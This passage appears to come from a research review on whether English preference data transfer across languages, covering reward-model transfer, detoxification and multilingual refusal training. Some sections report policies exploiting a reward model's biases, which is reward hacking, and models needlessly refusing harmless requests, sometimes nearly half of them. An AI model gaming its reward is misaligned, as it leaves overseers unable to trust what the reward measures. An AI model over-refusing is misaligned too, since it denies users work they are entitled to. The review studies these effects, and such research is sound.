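The English-trained model had the higher average in every comparison. Its advantage was largest on reasoning questions, where it beat the Llama model trained on Chinese by 26.7 points. It did worse in ordinary Chinese chat, by 14.0 points with Llama and 11.1 with Qwen.

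The experiment compares English preferences with translations of English preferences. Translation may well have damaged the code and mathematics in the training pairs, which would help explain the gap in reasoning. The experiment included no preferences from Korean or Chinese speakers, so it can't show how a reward model trained on their choices would have performed.

The explanation that Hong and colleagues offer starts from the model underneath. A multilingual language model already represents Spanish and Korean text in detail before anyone trains it to score answers. If preference training leaves those representations mostly intact, a scoring rule learned on English can work on them too. To check, they took each model's internal representations of one passage in five languages, stacked them as the rows of a matrix and computed the share of its largest singular value:

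$$f=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_{i=1}^{5}\sigma_i}$$

This share is 1 if all five rows point in the same direction, and 0.2 if they are equally long and at right angles to each other. English training kept it closest to its value in the original model, and Korean training raised it most. Hong and colleagues interpret this collapse as lost information, although one might expect a judgment to carry over more easily when languages look alike inside the model. Reward models with more of this collapse tended to be less accurate. The evidence comes from two small models and five training languages, so the correlation is worth following up but does not establish a cause.

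Wu and colleagues have a different explanation for why a foreign reward model sometimes trained a policy better than a native one. A reward model trained on Spanish may overrate certain Spanish phrases, and a policy writing Spanish can learn to repeat them. A policy writing German can't exploit that flaw because it hardly ever produces those phrases. Their direct evidence is thin, since simple word counts explained only slightly more of the variation in scores when reward models scored their own language (65%) than when they scored another (63%).

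Hong and colleagues also ran a smaller version of what became CroCo. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts and was then trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When the scores came from a reward model trained on English, the Qwen model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose by up to 9.3 points, with the largest gain in Spanish. Using a reward model trained on the target language did no better in any of the four languages.

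### Results in seven languages

Zhang and colleagues tested CroCo on EuroLLM-9B, a model built for European languages, and on a 3-billion-parameter Aya model. The table shows the results of training on all seven languages together. The test scores are averages over structured tasks such as reading comprehension, general knowledge and grammar, with the change from the starting model in brackets. The win rates, in per cent and adjusted for length, compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 498 open-ended prompts per language. The first win rate is from a Qwen judge and the second from a Magistral judge.

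| Language | EuroLLM, tests | Aya, tests | EuroLLM, win rate | Aya, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 65.0 (+1.1) | 48.4 (+0.1) | 53.8 / 51.1 | 61.0 / 49.3 |
| Dutch | 68.0 (0.0) | 58.5 (+0.3) | 58.4 / 55.2 | 66.3 / 53.7 |
| English | 56.8 (+0.3) | 54.1 (+0.4) | 54.9 / 56.9 | 55.5 / 47.4 |
| French | 52.2 (+0.8) | 45.9 (−0.3) | 58.3 / 54.4 | 60.1 / 53.5 |
| German | 47.4 (+1.2) | 42.4 (−0.1) | 56.8 / 54.7 | 62.0 / 53.3 |
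| Italian | 54.3 (−1.3) | 51.6 (+0.6) | 54.5 / 53.9 | 60.7 / 50.4 |
| Spanish | 51.8 (+0.9) | 42.8 (−0.5) | 57.0 / 53.0 | 61.3 / 54.9 |

On the structured tasks, EuroLLM matched or beat its starting point in six of seven languages and Aya in four. The average changes were tiny, at 0.4 points for EuroLLM and 0.1 for Aya. Zhang and colleagues also trained on one language at a time, which makes 14 settings for each model. They write that Aya improved in 11 of its 14 settings, but their results table shows improvement in 7.

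The Italian results are based on only three tests. The 1.3-point loss comes entirely from one of them, which covers the meaning of words in context. When EuroLLM was trained on Italian alone, it gained 3.6 points, nearly all from a single knowledge test.

Holding steady is still better than the losses under supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the translated dataset lowered EuroLLM's scores by 3.8 to 9.9 points, depending on the language, and fine-tuning on only the model's own highest-scoring answers still lowered them in four of the seven languages. Zhang and colleagues credit the contrast between the two answers in a DPO pair, which remains informative even when a poor translation degrades both. They may be right, but their fine-tuning runs used a learning rate 40 times higher than their DPO runs, so the models may have forgotten less under DPO partly because it changed them less.

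In the open-ended results, the two judges disagree about how much Aya improved. Its average win rate is 61% according to Qwen and 52% according to Magistral, which preferred the original Aya in Danish and English. Zhang and colleagues trust Qwen more because it picked the better answer in 90.8% of cases on a multilingual test, compared with 78.9% for Magistral. Another possible reason for the gap is that the Qwen judge shares some preferences with the reward model that labelled the training pairs, which is also built on a Qwen model. EuroLLM's gains are more consistent, with both judges putting it ahead in all seven languages, though several of these leads could individually be due to chance.

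CroCo had a modest effect against a stronger model, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The original EuroLLM won only 10% to 17% of comparisons with Gemma, and CroCo changed that win rate by between −2.1 and +4.9 points, according to the Qwen judge.

### Galician, Welsh, Maltese and Irish

The method would matter most where data are scarce, so Zhang and colleagues also trained EuroLLM separately on Galician, Welsh, Maltese and Irish. With Qwen as the judge, the trained model beat the original and the models from both kinds of imitation training in all four languages. Its margin over the original was larger in Galician and Welsh than in Maltese and Irish. The gap to Gemma 3 narrowed only in Galician and Maltese.

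These are smaller languages, but all four are European and use the Latin alphabet, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work in Amharic or Khmer. The trained model also gained slightly on structured tests in three languages it had not trained on, by 0.5 points in Norwegian, 0.4 in Portuguese and 0.2 in Swedish.

### Whose answers, and when

To test whether the model has to learn from its own answers, Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM on pairs that Aya had written. The average gain over the seven languages was 0.2 points, compared with 0.4 from EuroLLM's own answers (on-policy data). On-policy data did better in five languages, but Danish gained more from Aya's answers (1.7 points against 1.1) and Italian lost less. They conclude that the source of the answers matters and their quality doesn't. The experiment can't separate source from quality, because Aya is a third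 of EuroLLM's size and scores lower in every language. Answers from a model stronger than EuroLLM would have made a better test.

They also tried online DPO, with the same reward model scoring new answers during training. On the Danish tasks, training on stored answers raised EuroLLM's average by about 0.6 points, while online training kept it within 0.2 points of the starting score, with more fluctuation. Zhang and colleagues think the policy learned to exploit the reward model's biases. Dang and colleagues suspected the same when their longest RLOO run got worse. But RLOO also took its rewards from an outside model and had a higher average win rate than DPO on every dataset, so an outside reward model can't be enough to make online training fail.

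The online run also had fewer candidate answers per prompt, 16 compared with 64 in the offline run. If scores are roughly normal, the best of 64 lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 16 about 1.8. Zhang and colleagues call the comparison suggestive, which seems fair for a difference of half a point in one language.

### Labels from a translation model

Preference labels can come from a translation model instead of a reward model. *MAPO* (She, Zou et al., 2024) does this for mathematical reasoning, where models do better in English than in most other languages. The model being trained solved each problem once in English and several times in, say, Bengali. A translation model then computed how probable the English solution was as a translation of each Bengali one. Of each pair of Bengali solutions, the one with the higher probability became the preferred answer.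 DPO on these pairs trains the model to reason in Bengali as it does in English.

On a test of word problems, the average score of MathOctopus, a 7-billion-parameter model, rose from 41.2% to 57.4% across ten languages. Its score in Bengali rose from 27.7% to 48.8% and in Swahili from 39.4% to 56.0%. On a second test, the average rose by only 2.1 points, and the English score fell from 52.0% to 45.6%.

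Nobody checks the English solution used to make the labels, so if it is wrong, a Bengali solution with the same mistake is labeled as preferred. Agreement with English is still a reasonable target in arithmetic, where the right answer is the same everywhere. On a question about marriage or religion, labels made this way would train the model to tell Bengali speakers whatever it tells English speakers.

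*CROCO* includes MAPO as a baseline and reports that it did worse than EuroLLM in German, English, Spanish and French. But the baseline is a separate 13-billion-parameter model trained with MAPO, so the comparison shows little about what these labels would have done for EuroLLM.

### Which language to practise in

In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) give reasons for caution about training on English prompts alone, even if English preferences are good enough for labelling. They used group relative policy optimisation, the algorithm that Ali and colleagues compared with DPO, to train nine models separately on each of eleven languages. The tasks were logic puzzles and mathematics whose answers a program can check, so training needed no reward model.

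The table shows the average rise in accuracy across the nine models, in percentage points, on new puzzles of the types used in training. All nine were rewarded for reasoning in English, whatever the language of the puzzle.

| Tested in | Trained in the same language | Trained in English | Best other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 25.6 | 21.8 | 24.6 (Spanish) |
| Chinese | 27.5 | 20.5 | 22.6 (Russian) |
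| Bengali | 30.7 | 22.7 | 25.6 (Telugu) |
| Telugu | 31.2 | 18.9 | 23.1 (Bengali) |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 17.3 | 20.5 (Telugu) |

Training in any one language substantially improves results in every other, but English is often not the best source, and for Swahili it was the worst of the ten alternatives. Own-language data made the most difference for Swahili and Telugu, where it beat the next best language by 11.7 and 8.1 points. For French, it beat Spanish data by only a point.

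Much of that lead is specific to the types of puzzle used in training. On types that were absent from training, Swahili data beat the next best source for Swahili by only 0.8 points, and Telugu data had the same lead for Telugu. After training on Swahili or Telugu, the post-trained Qwen3 models also became much worse at unseen puzzles with English content, although they kept their performance in the language they had trained on. Dobler and colleagues ran each setting once and did not use a KL penalty, though one might have limited this decline.

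These results don't contradict CroCo, where the reward model's training data is in English but the policy is still trained in Danish or Italian. Dobler and colleagues vary the language the policy is trained in. CroCo's closest comparison, between DPO on English prompts and DPO on translated ones, is inconclusive. Translated prompts did better in four of six languages and on average (0.9 points against 0.4), but the averages reverse (0.3 against 0.6) without Italian, which had one erratic test. All six are also well-resourced European languages, closer to French than to Swahili in the table above.

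### What an English-trained judge can miss

The case for English-trained judges is weaker for most chatbot requests, which, unlike puzzles, don't have the same solution in every language. The reward model in CroCo picked the better answer 88.2% of the time across 23 languages on a standard test of translated English prompts and answers. The translated pairs keep the labels given to the English originals, so a high score shows that the reward model applies English judgments reliably in other languages, but not whether speakers of those languages would make the same judgments.

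Suppose someone asks in Maltese what to do for a neighbour whose father has just died. One answer is to send a card and give the family some space, and another is to go to the house that evening. Both answers are fluent and kind. An English-trained reward model will score one higher, and only people in Malta can judge whether that ranking is right. They would not all agree, since people within one country also differ, as the American and German ratings showed.

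Reward models seem less reliable in some languages than in others. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) finds that they judge culturally specific material better in English and Chinese than in Thai and Vietnamese. It also finds that reward models that only output a score, the type used in CroCo, generally do worse across languages than those that write out a judgment. *mR3* (2025) describes existing reward models as weaker outside English. Wu and colleagues expect less transfer on culture-specific tasks because their method assumes that a good answer in one language is still good in another.

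A labeller can also choose only from the answers the model writes. Community Alignment found that four independent answers to an everyday prompt rarely included one expressing traditional values. CroCo draws 64 answers, but the Aya model wrote its 64 at a very low sampling temperature, which makes them very similar. If none of them reflects a local custom, even a perfect judge has no such answer to reward.

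### Asking native speakers

Zhang and colleagues used no human judges, and Hong and colleagues relied on a language model for their win rates. Wu and colleagues used human raters who described themselves as native or advanced speakers. For some pairs of languages, the raters preferred the model trained with a reward model from another language to the untrained one in more than 70% of comparisons. Wu and colleagues aligned their models with PPO or by picking the best of several answers, not with DPO. They also used the human ratings to check the automatic judges. In Spanish, two language models' judgments matched people's in 60% to 66% of comparisons, close to how often people agree with each other. But half of these tasks were summaries, where local custom has little influence on which answer is better.

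The most careful test with native speakers is *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025), which compared two ways of making an assistant from an 11-billion-parameter model trained extensively on Norwegian text. One copy was trained to imitate machine-translated answers. The other learned online from its own Norwegian answers, graded by Mistral Nemo, a model that writes poor Norwegian. Five native speakers each spent 15 to 20 hours comparing 300 pairs of answers for fluency.

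The copy trained on its own answers scored 67.5% against the copy trained on translations, with ties counting as half. About a third of the comparisons were ties, so it won about 51% and lost about 16%. It scored 91.8% against Mistral Nemo, so it wrote much better Norwegian than its own judge. Samuel and colleagues then repeated the training with eight different judges and found almost no correlation (0.07) between a judge's fluency and that of the model trained with it. They attribute this to the model having learned Norwegian before training with the judge began. After a short round of fine-tuning on 1,000 English examples, the model trained only on its own answers.

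This is encouraging for CroCo, because its preference pairs also contain only the model's own answers. It is another sign that online training with an outside judge can work, at least when it is measured by fluency rather than knowledge tests.

But Samuel and colleagues asked the five Norwegians only how natural the text sounded, not which answer was more useful or better suited to life in Norway, and the judge graded each answer with access to an English reference answer. A model can write flawless Norwegian and still give advice suited to the United States. To test for this, researchers would need pairs of equally fluent answers that make different recommendations. Several speakers in each country would choose between them, and researchers could then compare how often the reward model agrees with those speakers and how often the speakers agree with one another.

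## Reducing toxic output in many languages with English preference pairs

English preferences may transfer better for toxicity than for advice, because people in Norway and the United States may want different advice, but few people anywhere want a model to produce slurs or threats. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained models with DPO on English pairs alone and measured the toxicity of their output in 17 languages. Earlier studies had found that training models in English to refuse malicious requests transferred little to other languages.

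### Toxicity before and after training

The training data were 24,576 English prompts, each with a preferred non-toxic continuation and a rejected toxic one. The test prompts were also openings of texts, not requests. Professionals had translated some from English, and others were written to draw out toxic text in a particular language. Each model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens per prompt, and Perspective API, an automatic service, scored their toxicity from 0 to 1.

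The table shows averages over the 17 languages before and after DPO. The first column of results gives the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations reached a toxicity score of 0.5. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and lower values usually mean more fluent text. The last column gives the proportion of two-word sequences that are distinct, a measure of diversity.

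| Model | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 | 0.83 → 0.81 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.6 → 25.4 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.3 → 17.0 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.8 → 18.3 | 0.78 → 0.66 |

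Toxicity fell sharply in every model, including the Llama models, which had been trained on little text in languages other than English. Perplexity rose by 13% to 37%. Some of that rise would occur even if the writing were just as good, because about 40% of the prompts contain toxic words and a toxic continuation fits those prompts better. The outputs also became less diverse, which is harder to explain without a drop in quality, especially in Aya 23.

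The two smallest models improved most, probably because Li and colleagues updated all of their parameters but trained the larger models with adapters, which change less than 2% of the parameters. When they also trained BLOOM 1.7B with adapters, it stayed more toxic than the fully trained version.

The reduction in toxicity varied by language. In mGPT, toxicity fell most in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech.

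### Neurons that respond in several languages

Li and colleagues looked for an explanation in mGPT's feed-forward layers, each of which contains thousands of neurons. If $x$ is the model's internal representation of the text at one position, such a layer adds

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_j a_j\,v_j,\qquad a_j=\phi(k_j\cdot x)$$

Here $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The key vector $k_j$ determines which texts activate neuron $j$, and the value vector $v_j$ determines which words become more likely when the neuron is active. The proposed mechanism is that some neurons respond to toxic prompts in many languages and also promote toxic words in many languages. If English training makes such a neuron less active, toxicity should fall in all of those languages.

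To find these neurons, they trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic English comments from mGPT's internal representations. They took the 100 value vectors most similar to the direction the classifier learned, and kept the 36 whose neurons were active while mGPT continued toxic English prompts. Several of these promote sexual words in English, Spanish, Russian and Arabic at once. But the researchers identified no toxic theme for at least 13 of the 36, and one neuron mostly promotes ordinary words for women and girls.

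They then changed the neurons' activations as the model generated text. Lowering the activations of all 36 neurons, out of 196,608 in the model, reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising the activations of four of them made mGPT continue "I want to" with sexually explicit text in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

This is good evidence that the neurons affect toxicity in several languages, but weaker evidence that DPO works mainly through them, because an experimenter can change an activation far more than training does. DPO reduced their activity in every language, but it also changed other neurons.

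Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, separated these effects in four other models, testing only in English. They gave the toxic neurons their post-DPO activations and left the other neurons as they were before training. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small changes spread across the feed-forward neurons, nearly half of which moved toward toxicity. Shared neurons may matter more in mGPT, which Yang and colleagues didn't test. But the transfer doesn't require a few special neurons, because small changes to many neurons could have the same effect if the model represents toxicity similarly in different languages.

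If training suppresses the neuron for words about women and girls, the model may avoid some harmless subjects, and that avoidance would still improve its toxicity score. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that detoxification can suppress legitimate dialect and identity-related speech.

### Predicting transfer with sentence retrieval

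If transfer depends on shared representations, it should be larger for languages that the model represents more like English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity with bilingual sentence retrieval. They recorded mGPT's internal representations of 200 toxic prompts and their translations. For each translated prompt, such as one in Korean, they found the English prompt with the closest representation and checked whether it had the same meaning. Retrieval accuracy is the share of correct matches, averaged over the model's layers.

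Across languages, this accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the percentage fall in the toxicity of mGPT's worst continuations. The correlation was 0.59 for BLOOM 1.7B, 0.66 for BLOOM 7.1B and 0.78 for Llama 2. With so few languages, the true value for mGPT could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 0.9, but the agreement between models makes a chance result unlikely.

Retrieval is a useful predictor because it needs only a few hundred translated sentences and no preference training, but the correlation doesn't establish that similar representations cause the transfer. It could also arise because Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the least text in mGPT's pre-training data, or because the languages that gained most are close relatives of English. Language family alone is a poor guide. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) finds that Indo-European languages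 tend to gain more from detoxification, but Hindi and Czech, both Indo-European, were among the languages that gained least in mGPT.

### What the toxicity scores leave out

Li and colleagues could test only languages that Perspective supports, all of which have substantial or moderate amounts of digital text, so their results give no direct evidence about Swahili or Javanese. Perspective was also their only measure of toxicity. If it recognises toxic Hindi less reliably than toxic Spanish, its errors account for part of the measured difference between those languages. A single score also can't represent groups who judge toxicity differently, as men and women did in Ali and colleagues' study. Other researchers won't be able to repeat the measurement after 31 December 2026, which Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service.

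Although some of the test prompts were written for particular cultures, Li and colleagues did not analyse culture-specific toxicity separately.

### Global and local harms

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) built their dataset around the distinction between global and local harms. Paid native speakers of eight languages wrote 7,419 harmful prompts and labelled each one global or local. Global harms, such as encouraging suicide, are those that people across the world recognise as harmful. Recognising a local harm takes knowledge of a culture or its history. For example, one Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao shouldn't be educated, and its harm is clearer to someone who knows that the Philippine education system has left out this indigenous group. About a third of the prompts were local, with the share ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

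The researchers trained an early version of Aya 23 8B in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. For each language, they used a language model to expand 100 of the human prompts, had two models answer them and used GPT-4 to choose the preferred answers. These safety pairs made up 15% of the training data, and the rest were general pairs. Unlike Li and colleagues, they trained in every language they tested.

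Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers reduced harmful output by 56.6% on prompts translated from English. Adding DPO mainly improved general quality, raising the win rate on ordinary requests from 67.4% to 71% while leaving the reduction in harmful output about the same, at 54.7%. On prompts written by native speakers, fine-tuning followed by DPO reduced harmful output by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi, but by only 32.1% in French, where local harm increased.

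In another experiment, Aakanksha and colleagues varied the kind of harm in the safety data. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful after fine-tuning and DPO. The first row is calculated from the reported reductions.

| Safety examples in training | Local prompts | Global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 26 | about 36 |
| Global only | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local only | 7.6 | 8.0 |
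| Both | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Training on global examples reduced local harm almost exactly as much as training on both global and local examples. Local examples worked best even against global harms, and the researchers don't explain why. They describe global harms as slightly easier to reduce because these fell by a larger percentage. Local prompts still led to fewer harmful answers after training because they had led to fewer before it.

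These figures depend on GPT-4 recognising local harm. In a check of the final model's answers, native speakers judged 30.5% harmful while GPT-4 judged 14.4% harmful, so GPT-4 understates how much harm remains. The two agreed on 79.7% of answers, but at those rates they would agree on about 64% by chance. The published comparison doesn't separate local from global prompts, so it can't show whether GPT-4 misses local harms more often.

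### Harmful answers to requests

A chatbot also has to refuse harmful requests, which is a different task from continuing a text without toxicity. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested whether English refusals transfer to 11 other European languages. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had altered to remove the tendency to refuse, then used DPO to make the models prefer refusals. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received harmful answers. The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

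| Training data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| All 12 languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training is insufficient. Results from the larger model support this: it gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian after English training and 1.5% after multilingual training. But the multilingual set was 12 times the size of the English one, and English pairs alone still removed most of the harmful answers. The original Llama models had already learned to refuse, so DPO may have restored that behaviour more easily than it could have taught it from scratch.

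English training made the smaller model safer on average than multilingual training did. But it also reduced the share of answers in the user's language by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A Czech speaker might therefore get a safe refusal in English, which would count as a complete success if only harmful answers were measured.

Gaps remain in lower-resource languages even when the training data include them. In *MPO* (multilingual reward gap optimisation), researchers translated 100 English safety pairs into six languages and trained Llama 3.1 8B on both the English and translated pairs. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on two tests, MultiJail first and AdvBench-X second.

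| Language | Before | DPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6 / 1.5 | 6.4 / 0.8 | 2.2 / 0.0 |
| Korean | 52.4 / 19.2 | 15.9 / 5.6 | 4.8 / 2.9 |
| Bengali | 49.5 / 40.1 | 22.9 / 8.8 | 12.4 / 7.1 |
| Swahili | 37.8 / 48.6 | 37.1 / 18.2 | 10.8 / 5.4 |

DPO made almost no difference in Swahili on the first test but cut the rate by more than half on the second, so it would be wrong to say that it never helps Swahili. MPO did better in every language shown. It computes the average log-probability per token of the safe answer minus that of the unsafe one, then trains the gap in each language to match the starting model's gap in English:

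$$\big(\beta\,\mathrm{gap}_{\text{target}}-\mathrm{gap}_{\text{English}}\big)^2$$

In this loss, $\beta$ only scales the target-language gap. Before training, the gap was 1.58 in English, 0.04 in Bengali and 0.05 in Swahili. The method uses the model's existing behaviour in English as the standard for other languages. This is suitable for harms that speakers of those languages also recognise.

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested languages absent from the safety data. They trained Qwen 3 8B with DPO in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. Its harmful-answer rate on MultiJail fell from 14.0% to 8.9% in Italian, but rose from 19.7% to 23.2% in Javanese and stayed at 94.9% in Swahili. A rate that high probably includes many unusable answers. The scoring in *MPO* explicitly counts unrelated answers as failures and only meaningful refusals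 as safe.

*SomaliBench Eval* (2026) used harmless questions to check for the same problem in four open models. Some of the gap between English and Somali came from poor ability to write Somali, but models that refused reliably in English often failed to refuse clearly in Somali.

### Needless refusals and newer models

A model can avoid harmful answers by refusing too many requests, and this over-refusal also varies by language. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) finds that Llama 2 models refused more harmless requests in Japanese and Chinese than in Italian and French. In *TukaBench* (2026), models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts overall. English and six African languages differed more clearly in off-target answers than in refusals, with off-target answers more common in the African languages.

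In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) measured both kinds of failure in eight open models across 60 languages. They compared English requests with translations and with versions that swapped some details for local people, groups or events. The table shows results for five of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, translated | Harmful, localised | Needless refusals |
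|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |

Models' safety in English was a poor predictor of their safety in other languages. Olmo looked perfectly safe in English, while Llama was least safe there. Qwen3.5's low rates show that current models can avoid a large average gap between English and other languages. GPT-OSS was nearly as safe but refused almost a third of the harmless requests. That figure may be too high, because human experts agreed with only 65% of the dataset's "harmless" labels.

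Neuwinger and colleagues found that localised requests drew fewer harmful answers than plain translations in all five models, but also revealed individual failures that translation alone had missed. They tested finished models, so the gaps may not come from preference training.

### Why toxicity might transfer more readily

Avoiding toxicity is easier for a model than being helpful. To reduce toxicity, DPO has to make certain words less likely, and the model may already connect those words across languages. A helpful answer in Korean also requires knowledge and fluent Korean, which English preference pairs don't provide.

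Li and colleagues and Dang and colleagues both trained Aya 23 8B with DPO on English data, which makes their experiments the closest comparison. Li and colleagues' toxicity pairs more than halved the share of prompts with a toxic continuation across 17 languages, whereas Dang and colleagues' general pairs gave a clear gain in English and almost none elsewhere. That fits the explanation, but the two experiments used different pairs, settings and measures. Toxicity reduction is also easier to show, because a dull or garbled continuation counts as non-toxic but would lose a comparison of helpfulness.

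Refusing a harmful request is harder, since the model has to recognise the harm and then refuse. Researchers disagree about which step fails. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) finds that models represent refusal similarly across languages but often separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) finds that harmfulness remains detectable inside models in 23 languages, but that the models fail to turn this recognition into refusal. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports only a weak connection between prompts in low-resource languages and the model's English safety representations. If that is right, more English training would do little to improve safety in those languages.

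The expected weakness on local norms is less visible in the data. In Aakanksha and colleagues' experiment, training on global examples substantially reduced local harm, perhaps because many local prompts are openly hostile and a model can recognise hostility without knowing the history behind it. But the experiment trained on all six languages, so it doesn't show that English examples alone would have been enough. A native speaker had also already judged the prompts harmful. A harder test would use remarks that are offensive in one community and ordinary in another, where a preference learned from English speakers could be wrong.
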